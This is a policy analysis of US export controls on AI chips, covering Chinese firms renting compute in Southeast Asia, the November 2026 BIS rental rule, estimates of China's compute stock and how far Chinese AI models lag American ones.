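A chatbot has to answer its users quickly, so its operator wants servers near them. A training run works through a fixed set of data for days or weeks without having to respond to users, so developers can train models thousands of miles away, wherever land and electricity are cheap and plentiful (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia has both, and its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, welcomed the data centre industry.

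Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia by late 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by TechSpot. People involved in the projects said the work had been moving abroad steadily since April 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were also expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

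The largest rental known in detail is a ByteDance project in Malaysia. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Southeast Asian company Aolani Cloud planned to buy 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips for ByteDance to use. By TPP, they equal about 82,000 H100s. When the plan became public in March 2026, Aolani said it was operating only about $100 million of hardware, or 4 per cent of the planned $2.5 billion. Announced projects are therefore a poor measure of how much hardware Chinese companies were using at a given time.

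Outsiders often cannot tell who uses a data centre. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that a campus in Johor, Malaysia, holds chips equivalent to 584,000 H100s, with equipment and buildings worth $17.9 billion. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips. If Chinese companies rented most of them, the campus would provide nearly as much computing power as King's estimate for the whole world.

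King's estimate of 670,000 is the low end of a range that extends to 9 million. To find the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not run cloud services, which left 16 million, and then the roughly 5 million used by leading American AI laboratories, which left 11 million. Further deductions reduced the number available for anyone to rent to about 9 million. Chinese companies cannot have rented all of these, because the cloud providers have many other customers.

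The lower limit comes from press reports of particular rentals. King thinks the true number is close to it, if the reports are accurate. King's estimate is probably too low, since reporters are unlikely to have found every contract, though some of the reported chips may have been planned rather than installed. ChinaTalk's analysts used a simulation to estimate about 1 million H100-equivalents, which would increase the computing power available to Chinese companies by at least 80 per cent, compared with more than 60 per cent for King's figure. Cloud providers could supply the true number, but as far as King knows they do not disclose it to the public or the US government.

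### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to regulate chips in third countries a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and divided countries into three tiers.

- Tier 1: the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, which could import chips almost freely.
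- Tier 2: most other countries, each with a limit on its imports.
- Tier 3: China, Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which remained largely cut off.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the limit for a Tier 2 country as a total TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A country could double its limit by adopting controls like the American ones, but had no way to move up to Tier 1.

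Some chips did not count towards the limit. A cloud company headquartered in a Tier 1 country could apply for approval as a "universal" validated end user, which let it build data centres in most of the world. JD Supra describes a second, "national" approval for companies based in Tier 2. The rule therefore favoured American cloud companies such as Microsoft, which could build in Malaysia with a single approval while a Malaysian competitor faced tighter limits. The rule also required a licence to export the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models.

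The limits would have constrained Chinese tenants indirectly, by reducing the number of chips they could rent. The campus in Johor now has nearly 12 times as much computing power as the basic limit would have allowed all of Malaysia to import in three years, although chips belonging to approved companies would have been exempt.

The main complaint was that the rule restricted everyone to stop a few buyers. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, called it "poorly calibrated" and objected that it covered older chips and consumer products, regardless of what customers did with them or how many they bought. Governments in Tier 2 also objected to how the rule grouped countries. Switzerland was in the same tier as Saudi Arabia, and the limits would have applied to Swiss universities that had no connection with China.

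BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still mattered. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) tried to clear up one point in guidance of 31 May 2026. BIS explained that the ban on unlicensed sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China was still in force because it predated the rule, but that genuine data-centre operators that otherwise obeyed the regulations did not have to shut down. The guidance left the rental business largely unchanged.

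### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 16 November 2026, in the week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS imposed the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. In an unusual step, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

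The rule still regulates the chip and does not treat computing time as an export, but it now takes account of who will use the chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, anyone shipping an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere, so the rule covers a large rental in an allied country such as Japan as well as ByteDance's in Malaysia.

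American export law treats a change in how someone uses a controlled item abroad as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the item. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers may therefore need a new licence if it later rents them to a Chinese tenant. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export. A server maker also cannot avoid the rule by building a few American chips into a mostly foreign product, because the usual exception for small amounts of American content does not apply.

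BIS will decide on licence applications for renting chips case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on buying chips for a Chinese-owned data centre abroad, where the presumption of denial remains. How much the rule restricts renting will depend on how many licences the administration grants.

Recommendation systems are exempt. ByteDance can keep using rented chips to choose videos for TikTok's users, but the same chips can also train a language model, so their owner will have to know what the customer is running on them.

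A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. The exemption does not cover renting to Chinese customers, so Google could send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, but would need a licence if it knew that they would provide a Chinese company with more than the permitted amount of computing power.

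Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline and continue the service "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until 19 January. The rule also tightens the checks on foundries and packaging companies, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters.

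### How many chips the threshold allows

BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12 million TPP in total. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can thus provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them fit. Nvidia rates the B300, in its 72-chip rack, at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity. Its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, and:

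12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

Two of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks stay within the limit and three exceed it. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s exceed it more than a hundredfold.

The limit is stricter for newer chips than the table suggests, because TPP overstates the B300's advantage in training. Two hundred B300s do about as much 16-bit training as 450 to 500 H100s.

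The 70-billion-parameter training run would take about eight months on 757 H100s, compared with under three weeks on ten thousand. A start-up could still use the 757 chips to train a small model or run a finished one for a moderate number of users, but a laboratory could not train a leading model at that speed.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an owner cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Several sites used together to train one model would probably meet this definition. If a company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected owners to answer users' questions, those sites might not, although the company would have 7,000 chips in all. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping equipment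 for Chinese customers separate, and expects the method of adding up capacity to be a main subject of the comments to BIS.

### First effects

Investors and suppliers reacted before anyone had been refused a licence. Shares in the Malaysian data-centre company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Nine days later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Dell and Supermicro told customers in those countries that they would not deliver existing orders.

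Banks stopped about $500 million in loans for Aolani's ByteDance project, and ByteDance may withdraw from it, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). Nanos and colleagues report that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. An executive at a cloud company told the Financial Times that "no one knows how to apply for this license" and called the result "absolute chaos in the region".

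These reports concern new equipment and investment. Chinese companies could still use the chips they had already rented, at least until the February deadline, so there is little evidence yet that the rule has reduced the computing power available to them.

Malaysia has the most to lose because it built much of its data-centre industry around foreign tenants. It had already tried to satisfy Washington by requiring permits from July 2025 for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. Like Singapore's prosecutions of alleged smugglers, those permits address smuggling but not renting. BIS now warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, impose further licence requirements on them or lower their status under American export law. To avoid these penalties, governments will have to find out who is using the servers on their territory, which is harder than checking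 what passes through their ports.

The rule also interferes with Beijing's policy of keeping most American chips off the mainland. Renting computing power abroad let Chinese laboratories train on Nvidia chips without giving Nvidia a larger share of the Chinese market. If the United States refuses most licences for large rentals, Beijing will have to let in more Nvidia chips or accept that its laboratories will work more slowly until Huawei can supply them.

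### Chips inside the United States

The rule's largest gap is in the United States. Selling a chip to a data centre in California is not an export, so the new control does not apply. Under BIS's old opinion, renting out the chip's computing power is not an export either. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

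ByteDance rented Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle, and Alibaba and Tencent discussed setting up data centres there, according to The Information, cited in TweakTown's *US rules allows Chinese firms to buy, rent NVIDIA AI GPUs*. CBS News found in November 2026 that Nvidia was selling advanced chips to at least two American companies under Chinese control, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries*. One, RiCloud AI, runs a data centre in San Jose and belongs to a company in Shenzhen. The other, Aivres, was to supply the servers for Aolani's project in Malaysia. The US government has not accused either of wrongdoing.

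Six months before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, warned that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese customers towards American ones, and recommended closing both routes together. American officials can inspect data centres more easily at home, but at present they generally have no legal grounds to stop the rentals.

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act, wherever the chip is. BIS could then require cloud companies to verify that their customers and the final users were allowed to have access, and could seek civil and criminal penalties against companies in the United States or abroad that failed to do so. The bill would not restrict anything until BIS wrote regulations under it. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January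 2026, but it had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among forthcoming measures.

### Is the rule worth its cost?

The main argument for restricting rental is that the controls should be consistent. The Carnegie Endowment argues that it makes little sense to forbid selling a chip to a customer while letting that customer rent all of its computing power. A model trained in Johor is as capable as one trained in Shanghai, and its developer can copy the finished parameters to China in hours. This argument is hard to rebut for anyone who accepts the chip controls.

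Cloud companies and third countries object to the burden on local firms. A Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian hospitals now needs a licence for its chips, while a nearby American competitor is exempt. The AI Diffusion Rule drew similar complaints. The new rule improves on it by naming five countries instead of more than a hundred and setting no national quotas, but the Malaysian company still needs a licence, and the exemption for American firms makes the policy look partly commercial. BIS could reduce the damage by quickly approving local buyers with no Chinese customers, but the confusion in November suggests that it had not prepared to do so.

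Enforcement is also difficult because a Chinese laboratory can rent through an intermediary in a third country. BIS struggled to establish what happened to Megaspeed's chips, and for rentals it would also have to establish who was logged in. Small rentals will probably escape notice, but large ones are harder to hide because they need financing, electricity and a long contract. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would draw about 36 megawatts before cooling, and Aolani could not pay for them without bank loans. The banks stopped lending within about a week of the rule taking effect, without waiting for a BIS investigation.

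Opponents of the controls also expect Chinese companies to turn to Huawei once they cannot rent Nvidia chips. The rule gives them another reason to do so in the long run, but Huawei can supply little soon. King's estimate of current rentals equals about three quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026, and Chinese customers have already ordered much of that output. American companies will lose rental income and some influence over Chinese developers, who would otherwise have kept working with Nvidia's software. But they had that influence only while the chips remained available, and the United States could not keep threatening to cut off the rentals forever without eventually doing so.

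## How much computing power and industrial capacity each country has

Chinese companies get computing power from American chips they bought legally, Chinese-designed chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. No government or company publishes a full count, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Five American companies own most of the rest.

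### Adding up the four sources

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the companies that sold the chips publish accounts. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which provide almost half of the legally imported computing power but are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. The 116,000 H800s that Nvidia sold in a single year provide more than half as much computing power as the H20s.

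Huawei's 1.25 million Ascend chips provide as much computing power as 701,000 Nvidia H100s, out of a total of 904,000 H100 equivalents from Chinese-designed chips. Nine smaller designers supply the rest. The largest of them is Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, whose 470,000 chips equal 70,500 H100s. Much of this Chinese-designed hardware relied on foreign manufacturing, because Taiwan's TSMC made many of the Ascends' dies.

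The estimate of rented chips is the least certain. Zakaria assigned ranges to the known projects of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in Southeast Asia and to data centres elsewhere, added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, and ran a simulation over the ranges. Zakaria also asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, but none would answer.

The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips. Zakaria is therefore probably wrong to doubt that Chinese companies can use such chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. One reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle than the delay.

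The range for the total is wider than it needs to be. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones, which would be right only if all four estimates were too low or too high together. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a 90 per cent range would run from roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The sources may also overlap, since a chip that Megaspeed rented to a Chinese company and later shipped to China could be counted twice, as both rented and smuggled.

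### Checking the total against demand

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino tried to reach the same number a different way, by estimating how much work China's chips do. The two authors did not compare results until both had finished.

Corvino estimates that serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. This covers chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance. Operators keep spare chips for busy hours, so Corvino assumes that the chips assigned to this work are in use 55 per cent of the time:

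237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

For training, Corvino starts with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds half again, on the assumption that Chinese laboratories understate their use. Extending this to five large laboratories, ten medium-sized ones, five state and military organisations and the developers of other kinds of model gives about 298 million H100-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80 per cent use provides 2,336 hours per chip:

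298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000

The two groups add up to about 559,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino then assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between runs:

559,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match with Zakaria's total is much weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino took the 20 per cent share from conversations and from the range that others commonly propose. A share of 10 per cent would give 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million.

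The calculation also appears to count idle chips twice, because the 559,000 already includes spare serving capacity and the eight months a year when training clusters are idle. On average, 271,000 chips are in use at any moment, 237,000 for serving and 34,000 for training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). If those are 20 per cent of the total, China has about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, half of Corvino's figure.

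An official number may be a better check. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the speech referred to 16-bit operations, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for the three sources other than renting. If it referred to 8-bit operations, the total equals only about 800,000 H100s.

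### Why Epoch AI's figure is so much lower

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. That is a little over a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's total is higher mostly because it counts more kinds of chips. Epoch AI includes Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that mainland customers bought legally. In Zakaria's figures, those categories come to 1.16 million, or 5.8 per cent of the world total. The other 1.7 million in ChinaTalk's total consists of smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers.

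| Figure | Bought legally or made in China | Smuggled | Rented abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips owned | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei only | No | No | Just over 5 per cent of the world total |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.8 million, or 14 per cent |
| Grunewald, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Smuggled and rented chips are almost half of China's total |

Grunewald's "almost half" also fits these estimates. In ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips make up 52 per cent of China's computing power. With Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling (660,000 H100-equivalents) and King's lower one for renting (670,000), China's total falls slightly to 2.7 million and the share to 49 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's computing power, but it counts only chips in China, not those rented abroad.

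In October 2026 Epoch AI published another estimate, using customs records to follow shipments from Taiwan, where almost all advanced AI chips are packaged. According to Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but about 10 per cent of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. The 10 per cent is close to what Epoch AI's ownership figure would be with smuggled chips added.

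Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary for the same reason. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency in November 2026, puts it at roughly seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought in 2026, puts it at nine to one. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, about 14 million H100-equivalents. That is 13 times what Chinese companies own, by Epoch AI's narrow count, but only five times what they can use, by ChinaTalk's count. The five-to-one ratio counts some chips on both sides, because American companies own some of the chips that China rents.

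Chinese officials and state media sometimes report a much smaller gap. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the engineer Wu Hequan as saying that China has 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent. Wu's measure covers more than AI chips, so it is of little use for comparing how much AI each country can train or run.

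### How quickly the totals change

All these totals describe the end of 2025 or shortly afterwards, and the industry has grown a lot since. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025 and projects similar growth in 2026.

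If the world's stock of AI chips triples again, it will reach about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. To keep a 14 per cent share, China would need about 8.5 million, or 5.7 million more than ChinaTalk counted. Huawei's expected output of 880,000 and at most 80,000 legally imported H200s would provide about a sixth of that increase. Smugglers and foreign data centres would have to supply the other 4.7 million, more than three times all they had supplied before.

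China's share has therefore almost certainly fallen, even though its total has grown. This is consistent with the customs study, in which the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The estimated gap in production is even wider. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing power in 2026 as the United States, according to the Hudson Institute.

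### Spending and investment

American technology companies are also spending far more than Chinese ones. The Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of American GDP, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Brookings puts the figure at $650 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

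Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls. The two causes are hard to separate because low Chinese spending on chips is partly a result of the controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, most of which they will probably never receive, so more money would not necessarily buy much more hardware.

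American AI companies also find it easier to raise money from private investors. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. These figures exclude state funding, which is more important in China.

### Electricity and construction

China's clearest lead is in electricity. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) gives its generating capacity as about 3,400 gigawatts, two and a half times the American total. China added 370 gigawatts in 2024, equal to more than a quarter of total American capacity, though most of it was solar and wind, which produce their full output only part of the time. Since 2022 a national plan has directed AI training to western regions such as Inner Mongolia and Gansu, where renewable power is cheap and plentiful.

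The American grid is under more strain. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, fell six gigawatts short of its reliability target in its latest auction for future generating capacity, even though prices reached the maximum allowed. Morgan Stanley forecasts a national shortfall of 47 gigawatts by 2028, after counting nuclear plants due to restart and gas turbines at data centres. For scale, *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 21 to 26 gigawatts. Chinese data centres used 140 terawatt-hours, an average of 16 gigawatts. Both countries' figures include servers not used for AI.

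China cannot yet make much use of its advantage in electricity, because its AI chips need so little of it. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts in China would draw about 2.5 gigawatts if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Even if Chinese chips used twice as much electricity for the same work, the total would be about 0.15 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Cheap power does make it more practical to use inefficient hardware such as Huawei's CloudMatrix, and it would become much more important if China could buy or make more chips.

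Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. It also calls the lead fragile, because limited grid capacity, permits and local opposition are becoming harder to overcome. American companies can put some of their chips in countries with spare electricity, such as the Gulf states, while Chinese companies generally can't import the chips to use spare power at home.

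### Researchers and research

China also produces more doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the United States, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute says Chinese developers have the same access as Americans to public data from the internet. According to the 2025 AI Index, China produced about 23 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2023, more than any other country, although American institutions produced more of the hundred most-cited papers.

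Some of the people China trains work for its competitors. Wang writes that American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to much more computing power. To the extent that researchers move for the computing power, a chip shortage also causes China to lose researchers.

These comparisons suggest that China would gain more from additional chips than from improvements in anything else, as McGuire argues. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against concentrating on whatever gives the United States its lead today, since China will rely on different strengths as the technology changes. The most likely example is electricity, because if chips become plentiful in both countries, the one that can power them will have the advantage. Huawei's production forecasts make it unlikely that China will have plenty of chips before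 2030.

### Who gets to use the chips

No single company can use all of a country's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 5 million, but it rented many of them to cloud customers and used others for its own products. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, probably had slightly less than half of Google's total. Together, the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepMind and Meta's laboratory) probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips.

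Some of the chips in the totals were not yet running. If companies take three months to install new chips, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, or about 12 million if installation takes six months.

OpenAI alone thus had about 1.5 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies owned on Epoch AI's narrow count, and 60 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for the whole country. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), which counts chips by user instead of owner, so far covers only American developers. There is no comparable breakdown for China, but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) described the country's hardware as scattered among dozens of developers. If 2.8 million H100-equivalents were split evenly among the 20 laboratories and state bodies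 in Corvino's training estimate, each would have 140,000, about a twelfth of what OpenAI had.

The largest sites also differ in computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent as much as the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

Parrack considers the objection that the Chinese government could pool its companies' computing power while the American government could not. Pooling all the computing power in ChinaTalk's total would, in theory, have given China more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But over a third of it was in data centres abroad that others owned, and the rest was a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and other chips that need different software. Pooling would also take chips away from the companies that use them to serve customers.

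Corvino estimates that 77 per cent of the Chinese chips assigned to either serving users or training models are used to serve users, and 23 per cent to train models. Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that many Chinese teams ran finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips and saved their Nvidia chips for training. Li found much the same division in 2026, after Chinese chips had taken more than half of the domestic market (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, DIGITIMES).

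ChinaTalk counts about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of the hardware that Chinese laboratories would prefer for training. This excludes Chinese chips and the H20 and its AMD counterpart, which are better suited to serving users. Only 217,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 per cent, came from legal purchases. Smugglers supplied 27 per cent, and the remaining 60 per cent was rented abroad, where large contracts now need an American licence.

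## How the chip shortage affects Chinese AI models

Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips than their American competitors, yet their best models have stayed within months of the American ones. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many tests into one score. The models that Chinese companies released in the summer of 2026 were roughly five or six months behind. It is harder to establish how much of the gap the export controls caused.

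### Measuring the gap in months

A lag usually means the age of the American model that a new Chinese model has just matched. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score on 31 March, so DeepSeek was eight months behind. Another method divides the gap in points by the speed at which the best models improve, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154.0 in November 2025, so:

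(154.0 − 144.6) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.67 years, or eight months

Measuring the gap in months and measuring it in points can give different results. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind closed ones on average in 2026, but 8 points behind. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. One reason is that a big American release immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change the age of the model that China has matched.

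In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) used Epoch AI's method to calculate a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models released 133 and 161 days earlier, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 projects a longer lag behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. On current trends, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match it in March 2027, 11 months after its release.

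The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), treats models like students taking an exam. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the results, using the formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability into points, so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

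GLM-5.2 is a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

| Chinese model | Released | American model of similar ability | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
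| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 8 months | Epoch AI's index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro (February and March 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |

The lag is shorter for models lower in the table, but the testers used different methods, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Alibaba's Qwen models no longer lead among Chinese models. Kimi K3 scored noticeably higher than Qwen3.7-Max on the index published by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

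The gap also varies by subject. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. In another test, with 41 software flaws to exploit, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

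Chinese models do best at programming. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4.1-Flash, released in September, scored 20.3 on ProgramBench, against 37.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. American companies have released newer models since then, so these results may understate the gap.

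### Why the scores can mislead

Release dates make the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. If an American company waits three months and a Chinese one waits a week, a five-month American lead by release date is a lead of nearly eight months by completion date. Only the release date matters to someone choosing a model to use, though.

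The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results. But 24 of the 35 covered vision or work as an agent (carrying out tasks in many steps), and none covered cybersecurity or long documents. On Artificial Analysis's index, which also gives a lot of weight to agent work and short programming tasks, scaling01 calculates a lag of only about a month and a half.

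V4 Pro is roughly level with models two months old on DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind on CAISI's. Much of the difference comes from tests CAISI used that are not public. Developers can train towards tests they have seen. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. DeepSeek's technical paper, as quoted by CFR, is more modest than its figures and places V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind.

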